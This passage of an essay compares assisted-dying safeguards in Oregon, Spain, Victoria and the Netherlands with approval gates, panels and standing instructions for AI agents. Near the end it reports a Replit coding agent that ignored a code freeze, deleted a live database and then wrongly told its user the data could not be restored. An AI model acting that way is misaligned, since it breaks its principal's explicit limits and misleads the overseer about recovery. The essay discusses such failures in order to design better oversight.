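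The Oregon exemption removes only the waiting periods, and every other requirement still applies. This is a sound way to build an emergency route for agents too, because urgency is a reason to drop the delay but doesn't show whether the request is genuine or whether details such as a payment's account number are correct.

It is harder to decide who can declare an emergency. In Oregon, a doctor must judge that the patient is likely to die before the waiting period ends, so a patient can't skip it just by saying she is in a hurry. Fraudsters routinely claim that a payment is urgent, so an email warning that a supplier will cancel the contract at noon should not be enough to unlock a faster route for an agent. The agent's gate should also require independent evidence, such as the due date in the signed contract or an alarm from the company's own security system.

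Agents can also do something reversible first, an option that a dying patient lacks. Relatively few software emergencies require the irreversible step within the hour. If an intruder is using a stolen password to copy a database, the agent can disconnect the database or disable the password at once, and leave the permanent deletion of the infected server for an engineer to approve in the morning. Disconnecting the database may cost the company a night's sales, so someone should decide in advance when the agent may do it.

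Whoever runs the gate should count how often people use the emergency route. In Oregon, 30% of cases skip the wait, which may be right because many people there ask when they are close to death. If 30% of a company's payments skipped the wait, that would suggest that staff had learned to call payments urgent to avoid it, or that the standard delay was too long for the work.

### Choosing the length

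More serious actions don't always have longer waiting periods. AWS's default delay for deleting an encryption key is twice as long as Oregon's wait between a patient's requests for assisted death. This makes sense because a mistaken deletion can take longer to notice. A patient can talk to her family and doctor within days, whereas a program that runs on the first of the month may not need the key for weeks. Even 30 days is too short for a key that a company uses only for its quarterly accounts, so the owner should disable the key for a full quarter before scheduling the deletion.

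A company can estimate the right waiting period from its own history. Suppose staff noticed 14 of 20 mistaken deletions within three days, 18 within two weeks and 19 within a month. If the notices and the cancel button had worked, a three-day wait would have caught 70% of the mistakes. A two-week wait would have caught four more, and a month-long wait only one more after that. The company should keep extending the wait as long as catching the extra mistakes is worth the extra delay. For old files that cost a few dollars a month to store, the full month is probably worth it, but for a payment to a supplier who needs the money on Friday, even three days may be too long.

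## Requiring approval from a panel or authority beforehand

In the Netherlands, Oregon and Canada, clinicians can go ahead once they have a confirming opinion and any waiting period has passed. Spain and the Australian state of Victoria also require a public body to approve the case first. Unlike the Dutch review after the patient's death, prior approval can prevent a wrongful death, but it delays every applicant, including those who plainly qualify.

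### Spain's commissions and Victoria's permits

Under Spain's 2021 euthanasia law, each region has a Guarantee and Evaluation Commission, whose members include doctors, nurses and lawyers. Once the patient's doctor and an independent doctor have both agreed, the patient's doctor has three business days to send the file to the commission. The commission's president assigns it to two members, a doctor and a lawyer, who can read the medical record and interview the patient and the doctors. If the two members disagree, the full commission decides.

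In Victoria, the Secretary of the Department of Health, a senior civil servant, decides whether to grant a permit and can delegate that decision. The two assessing doctors each submit an assessment through an online portal. The coordinating doctor also submits the patient's written declaration and final request, then applies for the permit. The doctor can't prescribe the drug without it. Victoria also has a review board, but according to the Victorian Department of Health it examines cases afterwards and doesn't grant or refuse applications.

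The Spanish figures below come from the Ministry of Health's *2024 Annual Report on the Provision of Aid in Dying* (2025), and the Victorian figures come from the Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025).

| | Spain, 2024 | Victoria, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two commission members, or the full commission if they disagree | The Secretary or a delegate |
| What they examine | Both doctors' reports and the medical record, with interviews if needed | The forms in the portal, with further information if needed |
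| Time limit for this step | About two weeks | Three business days |
| Applications | 929 completed | 837 started |
| Cases that reached this step | 529 | 634 |
| Refused at this step | 21 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Median time from first request to decision | 41 days | 20 days |
| Died before a decision | 225 | 171 |

Assisted deaths are rising in both Spain and Victoria. Spain recorded 565 in 2025, up from 426, according to Priego Digital's *La eutanasia permitió a 565 personas recibir ayuda para morir en España* (2026). In 374 of the 1,187 applications completed that year, the applicant died first, usually before the commission had decided, according to Derecho a Morir Dignamente (2026), a Spanish right-to-die association. In Victoria, assisted deaths reached 1.1% of all deaths in the year to June 2026, according to The Catholic Herald's *Euthanasia deaths in Victoria rise 400 per cent in five years*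 (2026).

A Spanish patient can appeal to the commission if either doctor or the two commission members refuse the request. Those two members can't take part in the appeal. The commission has 20 days to answer, and the patient can go to court if it rejects the appeal. In 2024, patients appealed 75 refusals and won 20. The commissions reversed almost as many refusals as they issued, though some of the 20 may have been their own. A panel can correct wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, an advantage that the usual arguments about strictness overlook.

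Victoria's appeal route is narrower. The patient can ask a state tribunal to review a finding about residence or decision-making capacity, but not a doctor's prognosis.

Prior approval also gives opponents a decision to challenge while the patient is alive. Derecho a Morir Dignamente (2025) describes two Spanish cases, Noelia's and Francesc's, in which relatives persuaded courts to suspend a request that a commission had approved. The association wants the law changed to prevent this. A relative who knew about coercion would need a way to challenge the approval, but one who merely disapproved could use it to keep an eligible patient waiting.

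### How many people die waiting for the panel

The Spanish figures show the stage at which applicants died, so the commission's delay can be separated from delays elsewhere in the process. Of the 308 applicants who died during the process in 2024, 115 died before their own doctor had reported, 65 while waiting for the independent doctor, 45 while waiting for the commission, and 83 after it had approved their requests.

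So about two people died waiting for a commission for every one that a commission refused. That ratio doesn't show that the commissions do more harm than good. The commissions took a median of 10 days, and patients they approved took a median of 15 more days to arrange the death, so some of the 45 would have died before then even without a commission. But some of the 83 might have had time for an assisted death if approval had come 10 days earlier. The ratio also leaves out any unsuitable requests that doctors dropped because they knew a commission would read the file.

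Victoria's permit takes much less time. The Secretary met the three-day limit in 99% of cases, and only 15 applications ended while a permit decision was pending.

The permit causes more trouble when a patient's condition changes. Each permit covers only one method, either the patient taking the drug or a doctor administering it, and a doctor may administer it only if the patient can't take it. If a patient loses that ability after getting a permit to take the drug, the doctor has to cancel the permit and apply for a new one. Since 2019, doctors have started 107 second applications, nearly all for this reason, and eight of those patients died before the decision. In each case the Secretary had already approved the death, and only the method had changed.

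### What a low refusal rate can mean

In Victoria, the Secretary refused 15% of applications for assisted-dying permits in the first year (41 of 278), then 9%, then 4%. Over the next three years, the Secretary decided 1,716 applications and refused none.

The Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board attributes the fall in refusals to doctors' growing experience with the forms and eligibility rules, and to improvements to the portal. Officials also check the forms as doctors submit them and point out problems, and the Secretary considers an application only when it is complete. A mistake that would have led to a refusal in 2019 now probably leads to a corrected form. This is better for patients, but the refusal rate is no longer a good measure of how carefully anyone examines the cases.

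A very low refusal rate could be right. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them don't qualify. The first doctor stops 80 of those, and the second stops 12 of the remaining 20. The panel then receives 908 applications, including eight from people who don't qualify, so a perfect panel would refuse only 0.9%. But a panel that refused eight applications at random would have the same refusal rate and would usually catch none of those eight people.

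Refusal counts also omit patients whose cases are never submitted. Doctors may hold back weak cases because they expect a refusal, which saves the panel's time, but some of those patients may have qualified. In Victoria, the law also stops doctors from raising assisted dying themselves, and the board says it keeps hearing of practitioners who ignored or obstructed requests.

Different data would distinguish the explanations:

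| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Earlier checks removed the unsuitable cases | A second panel re-examines a random sample of approved files, without knowing the result, and finds few errors |
| Doctors held back weak cases | Records of requests that doctors never submitted show why, and how many of those patients qualified |
| The approval is a formality | The panel approves planted files that contain serious errors, and rarely asks questions |

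Spain's refusal rate falls at each stage, from 12.4% for the patient's own doctor to 6.6% for the independent doctor and 4.0% for the commission. This could be because the earlier checks work, or because the commission trusts two doctors who have already agreed. The ministry breaks down refusals by region and illness but doesn't give the commissions' reasons, which would help show which explanation is right. Sending the same anonymous files to several commissions to see whether they agree would help more.

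In its later reviews, Victoria's board found nine cases in 2024–25 that broke the rules. Most involved late forms or late return of unused drugs, and none of the late forms affected eligibility. But in one case someone had witnessed the patient's written declaration incorrectly. The declaration is part of the permit file, so if that patient received a permit, the check beforehand missed an error in the paperwork.

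An official reading a file also can't see what will happen later in the patient's home. In 2026 Victoria reported that a person had died after taking drugs meant for their partner (The Catholic Herald's *Victoria reports death after partner took unused assisted dying drugs* (2026)). An official would have struggled to foresee this from the partner's application, however carefully they read it.

### The panel proposed for England and Wales

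Parliament recently debated a more demanding panel requirement for England and Wales. Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, introduced the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill on 17 June 2026 (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). The bill would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The House of Commons rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270 (paNOW, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*). The Commons had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes in 2025, but it stalled in the House of Lords.

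In the 2025 version, each panel had a senior judge or lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker. It had to hear from at least one of the doctors and normally from the patient, and could approve a request only if all three members agreed. The panels replaced an earlier plan for a High Court judge to approve each case.

Some critics thought the panel was too weak. It couldn't compel witnesses to attend or hand over documents, and it didn't have to hear from the family, who might be the only people who knew about pressure on the patient. Only the patient could ask another panel to reconsider a decision, so nobody could challenge a wrong approval in the same way. Supporters replied that a psychiatrist and a social worker were more likely than a judge to recognize coercion.

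Others objected that someone with a few months to live would have to go through a hearing after satisfying two doctors. Every panel also needed a psychiatrist, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists warned in 2025 that there weren't enough. Derecho a Morir Dignamente makes a similar complaint about Spain in *Datos informe de eutanasia 2024* (2026). A third of applicants there die during the process, which the group blames on refusals and missed deadlines. But 180 of those 308 applicants died before their case reached a commission, so abolishing the commissions would leave most of the problem in place.

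The two objections are compatible. A panel can take weeks and still miss coercion, especially if it relies on what the doctors wrote.

A panel also can't establish a fact that nobody knows. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and surgeon, told the Commons that he is wrong about half the time when asked whether a patient has six months to live. The panel of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker would have had to rely on forecasts like his. MPs voted on the whole bill, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the panel.

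### Change-approval boards

Some software companies have long required a change-approval board, usually made up of managers and engineers from outside the development team, to agree before a change goes live. They hope the outsiders will notice risks that the team has missed.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on surveys that asked software professionals how their teams approved changes and how well they delivered software, as measured by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed fixing.

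Teams that needed outside approval did worse on all three measures of speed, and outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with performance. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents whose organizations required it were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

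This is good evidence against sending every change to a board, but it can't show how boards affect failure rates. A bank with old, fragile systems is more likely to have a board than a start-up. If the board brought the bank's failure rate down to the start-up's level, a survey would find no difference between them. A company might also set up a board because of a bad outage, which would make boards look harmful. DORA tries to account for some differences between organizations, but it can't assign boards at random. It also relies on people's own estimates of how often changes fail. The 2019 survey collected these in broad bands, so a team that cut its failure rate from 12% to 4% would have stayed in the lowest band.

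The failure rate is also the wrong measure for irreversible actions. It counts a broken web page that an engineer fixes in five minutes the same as the permanent loss of a customer database. A board that prevented one such loss in ten years would barely change the rate, yet might easily have been worth having. Most software changes can be reversed, and for those the DORA findings are a strong reason to prefer quick review by a colleague and a reliable way to undo them.

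Boards can make changes riskier. If approval takes two weeks, a team has an incentive to combine 20 small changes into one large change, which is harder for the board to understand and for the team to fix if something breaks.

### Which agent actions could go to a panel

Panel approval makes sense for an AI agent's action that is rare, can wait at least a week, and could cause a loss too large for one person to approve. The decision should also depend on facts that someone can put in a file and that won't change while the panel reads it. Permanently deleting a hospital's archive of old scans fits this description, as does publishing a dataset drawn from personal records. Blocking an intruder doesn't fit because it can't wait, and neither does a stock trade, because the price will have moved before the panel meets.

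The clinic manager's deletion of old patient records would also be a good candidate, because the panel could include someone who represents the patients.

The file should state exactly what the agent will do and to which data, who could suffer a loss, what entitles the principal to impose that loss, and how the backup was tested. The agent can assemble the file, but the panel needs its own access to the systems and the people involved, as Spain's commissions have. Otherwise it can check only whether the agent's account is consistent. The approval should cover that one action and expire after a fixed time. If only the method changes, as with Victoria's second permits, one member should be able to approve the change that day without reopening the whole case.

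The main constraint is the panel's time. Suppose a company has three panel members who each work on it one day a week, or about 32 hours a month. Each member spends three hours on a case: 90 minutes reading the file, an hour questioning the people involved and reaching a decision, and 30 minutes checking corrections. The panel can then examine about 10 cases a month, or between about five and 20 if cases take twice or half as long. Catalonia's commission, Spain's busiest, approved 174 cases in 2024, or about 15 a month, and it can divide them among several pairs of members. Murcia's dealt with eight in 2025, according to MurciaSalud.

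Ten cases a month is very few for software. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a month and 0.8% are irreversible, the panel could examine only ten of those 800, or one in 80. The company would have to send the panel the calls that could cause the largest losses and use less demanding checks for the rest.

The rule for deciding when to ask gives a rough threshold for panel review. Nine hours of the members' time at $100 an hour costs $900. If 2% of the proposals that pass the earlier checks are still wrong, and the panel catches half of those, a review is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $900 / (0.02 × 0.5), or $90,000. Including the cost of the delay would raise that threshold. Like the rule, this calculation covers only the company's own losses.

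If more than 10 cases a month pass the threshold, the company needs a second panel or a way to make some of the actions reversible. If the same three people had to read faster, they would eventually approve files they hadn't understood.

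## Relying on instructions given in advance

A panel that can examine ten cases a month has to leave almost everything else to other checks. A principal can also reduce the number of case-by-case decisions by making some in advance. For example, a company might authorize its agent to pay any invoice under $1,000 from a known supplier, so that nobody has to approve each payment. This is called a standing instruction, and it can either permit or forbid something.

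The nearest equivalent in assisted dying is the advance directive, a written request that a patient makes while competent, to take effect once she no longer is. In the Netherlands it has the same status as a spoken request. The doctor has to work out what the patient meant and whether the request applies to her present condition, without her help. The best-known Dutch case took four years to resolve, largely because the directive was unclear about who would decide when to carry it out.

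### A directive with two versions

About four years before her death, a Dutch woman learned that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid that. She soon wrote a directive with a clause on dementia, and in January 2015 she changed the clause's first and last sentences. Buijsen quotes both versions.

| | Original version | January 2015 version |
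|---|---|---|
| When she wanted euthanasia | While "still somewhat competent" and no longer able to live at home with her husband | "when I consider the time right for such" |
| How the clause ended | She trusted that she would receive euthanasia "voluntarily" once her life had reached the state described | She trusted that she would receive it "at my request" once her quality of life had become so poor |

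The original version seems to describe a time when she could still take part in the decision, and the later one leaves the timing to her. Neither makes clear what a doctor should do once she could no longer judge when the time was right or make a request.

During her last year she told her general practitioner several times that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home, but she never asked for it then. At home she often said she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". At some point that year she lost the ability to decide about euthanasia. Seven weeks before her death, at the intake interview for a nursing home, her husband asked the doctor there to act on the directive.

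According to the RTE's judgment, the woman regularly told carers in the nursing home that she wanted to die, though the doctor thought she no longer understood the word "euthanasia". But several times, when the subject of dying came up, she said it wasn't that bad yet. Another doctor who saw her found her cheerful. The nursing-home doctor, a geriatrician, consulted two independent doctors and decided to go ahead.

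On the day of the euthanasia, in April 2016, the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, so that she couldn't resist. Her husband and daughter knew. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip. While the doctor was injecting the first lethal drug, the woman woke and tried to sit up. Her family held her down, and the doctor quickly gave her the rest.

### Five rulings

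| Body | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The doctor had not met the criteria on the request and on medical care | The two versions excluded each other, and the doctor should have stopped when the woman moved |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous, and the doctor never tried to discuss her plan with the woman |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced to a warning | It agreed about the faults but gave the doctor credit for thorough preparation |
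| District Court of The Hague, September 2019 | Cleared of any crime | The woman had made a serious request, and the doctor had no duty to confirm it with her |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Upheld the District Court and quashed the warning | A doctor may interpret a directive, and some inconsistency about timing does not invalidate it |

It was the first prosecution of a doctor for euthanasia since the 2002 law took effect. The prosecutors charged her with ending a life on request and, as an alternative, with murder, but asked the court not to punish her. They wanted the courts to clarify the law.

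The main dispute was whether the woman had asked for euthanasia in this situation. The review committee doubted that she had meant the directive to replace a spoken request. The District Court replied that if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment, the directive would only have announced a later request. It said everything else she had said was evidence against that reading. The Supreme Court added that she had clearly named the move to a nursing home as the moment for euthanasia.

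The courts' reading fits what she kept telling her general practitioner, but it gives no effect to her 2015 changes, which added words about choosing the time herself. Buijsen calls the reason for those words a mystery and regrets that the case never went to the Court of Appeal, which could have re-examined the facts.

The committee's argument from irreversibility is weakened by the fact that refusing someone who can never ask again is also permanent. If the woman was suffering as the doctor believed, refusing would have left her for years in the place she had most wanted to avoid, though it would have saved her life if the doctor had misread her.

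The rulings also conflict on whether the doctor should have asked the woman. The doctor had said that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had told her not to, because dementia had made such statements meaningless. The regional disciplinary board rejected this, pointing out that even the rules on compulsory treatment require an attempt to get the patient's permission in terms she can understand. The District Court held that nobody can verify a wish with a patient who can't form one, and that a duty to ask would make the directive useless.

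### The Supreme Court's rules

In an English summary of its judgment, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) set out when a doctor may act on a directive in advanced dementia:

1. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will.
2. The doctor may interpret the request from the circumstances as well as from its wording.
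3. The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition differs from the one she had in mind.
4. All the other due care criteria still apply, including unbearable suffering.
5. There is reason to consult two independent doctors, not just one.

If the patient has no serious physical suffering, her directive must also make clear that she would find the dementia itself unbearable. The court accepted that a doctor may beforehand sedate a patient who might behave unpredictably.

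Under the third rule, a patient who changes her mind while competent revokes the directive. After she loses competence, a protest no longer counts as a revocation, but the doctor must still treat it as evidence of her current state. Asscher and van de Vathorst point out in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that a patient who seems content therefore can't receive euthanasia, even if her directive requests it. They broadly welcome the ruling, and both receive funding from the NVVE, the Dutch right-to-die association.

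By this standard, the woman's remark that "it's not that bad yet" could not cancel her directive, but it counted against the claim that she was suffering unbearably. The review committee had considered this and still accepted the doctor's judgment, reasoning that a patient doesn't have to suffer every minute of the day. That seems fair as a general rule, but it still leaves a doctor to decide which of a patient's contradictory remarks to believe.

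### The changed code and a later case

In November 2020 the review committees revised their code to match the ruling. According to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020), the new text gave doctors room to interpret a directive and largely let them judge whether the patient was suffering unbearably. Doctors no longer had to agree the time or manner of death with a patient who couldn't understand the subject, and they could sedate her beforehand if she might become agitated. The change on sedation was contentious. After the 2016 case, 220 doctors had placed an advertisement saying they would never secretly sedate a patient before euthanasia.

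The current *Euthanasiecode* (2026) keeps these freedoms but adds duties. The doctor must try to communicate meaningfully with the patient, including about the plan to end her life, though he doesn't have to ask whether she still wants to die. He may leave out a conversation about the procedure if it would badly upset her or she can't follow it. She must be in the situation she described, and he must also conclude from her consistent behaviour that she is suffering. Besides the usual consultant, he will normally need an expert in her disease to examine her independently. If their opinions conflict, he should generally consult another.

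RTE's *Judgment 2020-118* (2020) shows how much interpretation these rules allow. A woman in her seventies had signed a directive at a notary's office four and a half years before her death. It referred to suffering without hope and a life unworthy of her, without explaining either. About sixteen months before she died, she moved to a new general practitioner, who noticed how vague the directive was and asked her to explain. She said she didn't want to live in a nursing home, depend on others for everything or fail to recognize her children. By the time her husband asked for euthanasia, she no longer recognized her children, needed help with everything and faced admission to a nursing home.

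The first consultant to visit saw her crying and wandering around the house but didn't think she was suffering unbearably, and suggested a trial of about six weeks in a nursing home. The visit upset the patient for days, and the consultant later telephoned the husband to apologize. The doctor called another consultant, who watched family videos, talked to the people caring for her and concluded that she was suffering unbearably. She died nine days after his visit.

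The committee found that the doctor had acted with due care. It accepted her statement that she had not been looking for a favourable opinion and would have taken a negative one from the later consultant seriously. She had also given detailed reasons for setting aside the earlier opinion. But the committee was lenient about the independent expert. The doctor had only asked a geriatric specialist to comment on the file, and the committee decided that this, together with her other consultations, was careful enough.

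Two trained assessors had disagreed about whether the woman's distress was unbearable, and her own words didn't settle the question. She often said "I don't want this", sometimes unprompted, and may have meant her illness, the visitor or the plan to end her life. The doctor found such remarks hard to weigh and concluded only that they didn't contradict the directive.

This case was clearer than the one from 2016 because the doctor had asked what the vague phrases meant while the patient could still explain them. The doctor therefore didn't have to guess from the document alone. Doctors can't always have that conversation in time, but an agent's builder can require one like it on the day a principal gives a standing instruction.

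### Earlier wishes and present interests

The rulings settle Dutch law, but not whether a person's earlier wishes should govern what happens to her later. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that they should. He separated experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or being free of pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He imagined that Margo, a cheerful woman with severe dementia whom he based partly on a real patient, had once asked not to live on in that state. Dworkin thought others should respect her request because she made it when she could still judge her life as a whole.

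Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known reply in 1995. She argued that many people don't think of their lives as a story that needs the right ending, and that someone who has never had dementia may be badly mistaken about what it will be like. She also argued that a doctor has to protect the patient now in front of him, who may be enjoying her days.

Some philosophers go further and doubt that she is still the same person. If she isn't, directives would become what Allen Buchanan called "sinister devices to subjugate other persons", as quoted in *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution* (Hughes, 2020). Hughes argues that the District Court's verdict can't resolve this. At most, it implies that one patient remained the same person in the eyes of the law, and another with more severe dementia might not.

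Dutch law follows Dworkin in letting a doctor act without the patient's present agreement, and Dresser in protecting a patient who seems content. According to Hughes, Asscher and van de Vathorst would drop the law's requirement of present suffering, but he finds their case for this weak. They argue that nobody can rule out that death is in the interest of a person with advanced dementia. The same is true of almost anyone whose mind we can't read, and it is a poor reason to kill someone who appears happy.

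The requirement of present suffering also makes the philosophical dispute less important in practice. Dworkin and Dresser disagree most sharply about patients like Margo, whom Dutch doctors are not allowed to help die. When a patient is plainly miserable and had asked for euthanasia in that condition, granting the request may well serve both her earlier wishes and her present interests. Doctors' main difficulty is finding out how she feels, and a theory of interests doesn't help them with that.

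Hughes worries more about using remembered conversations to interpret a directive. A doctor may misremember, and relatives may have interests of their own. If a patient can explain her wishes in conversation, somebody can write the explanation down, which is safer than relying on memory later. Courts that uphold badly written directives may also give people less reason to write good ones. Hughes still accepts that a doctor should consider remembered conversations when the patient can no longer explain her wishes, since ignoring that evidence may be worse.

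Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court's reasoning. The law applies to a patient "no longer capable of expressing her will", which, read literally, covers only someone in a deep coma. The court chose a wider reading based on parliamentary debates some twenty years old. It never mentioned the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges a country that permits euthanasia to protect people who can't decide freely and with full understanding. Buijsen concedes that the court's interpretation may be right, but thinks the court did not justify it. The criticism is fair, though the literal reading would have made directives useless for most people with dementia, and the parliamentary record shows that legislators meant to include them.

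### How rarely doctors act on directives

Very few people receive an assisted death on the basis of an advance directive. The Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) say they judged 11 such cases in 2025, including four that doctors had reported in 2024.

| Year of report | Dutch reports based on dementia | Patient no longer competent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
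| 2012–2019 | 947 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 427 | 6, on incomplete data | 1.4% |
| 2025 | 499 | 7 | 1.4% |

The figures for 2012–2019 come from Buijsen, and those for 2024 come from a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. In it, members of the liberal VVD party contrast the six cases with the large number of people who have written a directive. If none of the four late cases was among the six, the 2024 share would be 2.3%.

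The 2020 ruling and the new code were supposed to make doctors less afraid to act on directives. Cases based on directives have risen, but roughly in step with all euthanasia for dementia, so there is little sign that the ruling and code had a large effect. There are so few cases that a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

Many doctors don't want to end the life of someone who can't confirm the request. In the one case of this kind that the committees describe in their 2025 report, the patient's own doctor refused on principle, and a relative turned to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a centre that takes on requests other doctors decline. A doctor from the centre visited the patient six times in two months before agreeing. Other doctors refuse because they conclude that the conditions aren't met. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld* (2026) describes a nursing-home doctor whose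 patient's children were pressing him to act on her directive. He declined because she lay comfortably in bed and he saw no suffering, and the centre's adviser supported him.

Patients know that a directive may not work. DutchNews.nl reports that most doctors advise people with dementia to choose euthanasia at "five to twelve", while they can still decide. Of the 499 people with dementia who received euthanasia in 2025, 492 did so while they could still decide. Some of them may have given up months or years they would have enjoyed, because if they had waited, nobody might have acted on their directives. Anyone arguing for strict rules on directives should consider that loss, even though the committees have no way to count it.

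Belgium's rule is narrower. A doctor may act on an advance declaration only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious, so a declaration doesn't help someone who is awake and has advanced dementia. Six of the country's 4,486 euthanasia cases in 2025 rested on a declaration, according to FCCEE's *Euthanasia*, a set of figures from the federal review commission. The rule avoids the hardest questions in the 2016 case, since an unconscious patient can't say "not now", but it does so by excluding most of the people who write directives because they fear dementia.

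Quebec has accepted advance requests since 30 October 2024. The person must already have a diagnosis of a serious, incurable illness that will take away her capacity, such as Alzheimer's. With a clinician's help, she describes the signs that should lead to assisted death, and she can name a trusted person to alert the care team when they appear. Clinicians must later confirm both the signs and the suffering. This is close to what Hughes recommends, because an expert helps to draft the request while the patient can still answer questions. Federal criminal law doesn't allow advance requests, apart from a limited waiver of final consent, so Quebec instructed its prosecutors not to bring charges when clinicians follow the provincial rules. Bill C-41, proposed by the federal government, would remove the conflict between federal and provincial law by permitting advance requests in provinces that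 allow them.

### Standing instructions for agents

A standing instruction to an AI agent can go wrong in many of the same ways as an advance directive, but the remedies differ because someone can usually correct the instruction.

| Source of doubt | Dutch rule for directives | Rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The patient must have asked for euthanasia in this very situation | The instruction names the action, the target and a limit, and anything outside them needs a new decision |
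| Conflicting versions | The doctor may interpret, but a serious contradiction can rule out euthanasia | Hold the action and ask someone with authority over both instructions |
| Age | No expiry date, but an old directive raises more doubt unless the patient has reaffirmed it | A permission expires on a set date, and a prohibition lasts until someone lifts it |
| Changed circumstances | The patient's condition must match the one she described, and she must be suffering | The gate checks the facts that the permission depended on |

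**Scope.** Hughes describes a tension that applies to both fields. A narrow instruction fails when an irrelevant detail changes, and a broad one may cover things its author never considered. "Keep the server tidy" is too broad, because it could cover deleting a customer's only copy of a contract. "Until 31 March, delete log files older than 90 days from the test server, up to 50 gigabytes a week" is specific enough for the gate to check. If the agent finds old log files on another server, it has to ask before deleting them.

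Interpreting an instruction generously is riskier for an agent than for a doctor who has known the patient for a year. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from its classifier assuming consent that the user hadn't given. Keeping notes between sessions adds to the problem, because an instruction with three conditions may be reduced to "user allows deletions", much as a doctor may remember only the gist of a conversation. The gate should therefore check the principal's exact words, stored where the agent can't edit them.

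Belgian advance declarations for euthanasia used to expire after five years, but Belgium abolished that limit for new ones in 2020. An expiry date is harsh on a patient who has lost the capacity to renew, because her request lapses when she needs it. It is only a small burden on an AI agent's principal, who can renew a permission in a minute. It also ends permissions that would otherwise stay in force after the person who gave them has left. Philosophers have questioned whether a patient who has lost capacity is still the person who made the request. When a manager leaves a company, her successor is clearly a different person and should have to confirm the permissions she inherits.

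Prohibitions, by contrast, should not expire automatically. If "never email this customer" expired unnoticed, the agent would start sending messages that somebody had good reason to forbid.

Circumstances can change after a permission is given. Suppose a principal lets an agent delete old log files because a nightly backup keeps copies, and somebody later cancels the backup. The permission still covers every old file, but the reason for it is gone. The Dutch code deals with this problem by requiring that the patient's situation match the one described in the advance request and that the patient be suffering now. The principal should likewise write the reason into the permission as a condition that software can test, such as "only if last night's backup succeeded".

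### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

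Unlike the Dutch directive, Lemkin's instruction was recent and clear, and he was there to answer questions. His order to change nothing without permission plainly covered data, even if the term "code freeze" alone might not. A better reading of his words wouldn't have helped, because the freeze existed only as text that the agent could disregard.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. These are the right kind of remedy, because an important prohibition should take away the agent's ability to break it, for example by withdrawing its permission to write to the database until a named person restores it. The principal should also test for herself whether the data can be restored, since she could not have relied on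 this agent's account of what was recoverable.

The incident shows that a principal shouldn't rely on a written prohibition, though one user's experience with one product can't show how often agents break prohibitions.

### Doubt is a reason to ask

Directives exist because the patient can no longer answer. That is why the District Court refused to require confirmation and why Hughes accepts remembered conversations. An agent, however, can usually ask its principal, so the Dutch rule that lets a doctor interpret unclear words is a poor model for agents, even if it's right for doctors.

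Whether an agent should act on a standing permission depends on whether it can ask the principal, and not only on how sure it is. Suppose it is 95% sure that the permission covers an action, which is worth $100 to the principal if she did permit it and costs her $500 if she didn't. If nobody can ask her, the agent should act, because the expected gain is 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $500, or $70. If asking costs $2 and she answers correctly, the agent should ask, because the expected gain is then 0.95 × $100 − $2, or $93.

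With these figures, the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.6% sure. Few agents can estimate their own certainty that precisely, so a simpler rule is better for irreversible actions. The agent should ask whenever an action doesn't clearly fall within the permission. If someone other than the principal would bear the loss, the calculation doesn't apply, and a standing permission is no better than a new one from the same person.

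Asking the principal about every action would defeat the purpose. Suppose an agent pays 300 invoices a month, and 270 of them clearly fall within a standing permission. The principal has to review only the other 30, which she can read properly. If she had to review all 300, she would probably develop approval fatigue.

Sometimes the principal can't answer because she is asleep, in hospital or no longer with the company. If waiting does little harm, the agent should wait. Otherwise, it should contact a deputy she named in advance, like the trusted person in Quebec, or take a reversible step. The agent faces the Dutch doctor's problem only if all of these fail, and even then it should treat doubtful permission for an irreversible action as no permission.

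### Two instructions that conflict

An online shop records its customer-service calls. In March, the operations manager gives its agent a standing instruction: "On the first of each month, delete call recordings older than 12 months." On 12 September, the shop's lawyer writes, "Keep everything about Brandt until the dispute is settled." Brandt supplied kettles that may have been faulty. On 1 October, 4,000 recordings are due for deletion.

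Two common rules for resolving conflicts give opposite answers. If the latest instruction takes priority, the agent must keep anything about Brandt. If the most specific one does, the agent deletes all 4,000 call recordings, because the manager mentioned recordings and the lawyer didn't. Neither rule defines what "about Brandt" covers.

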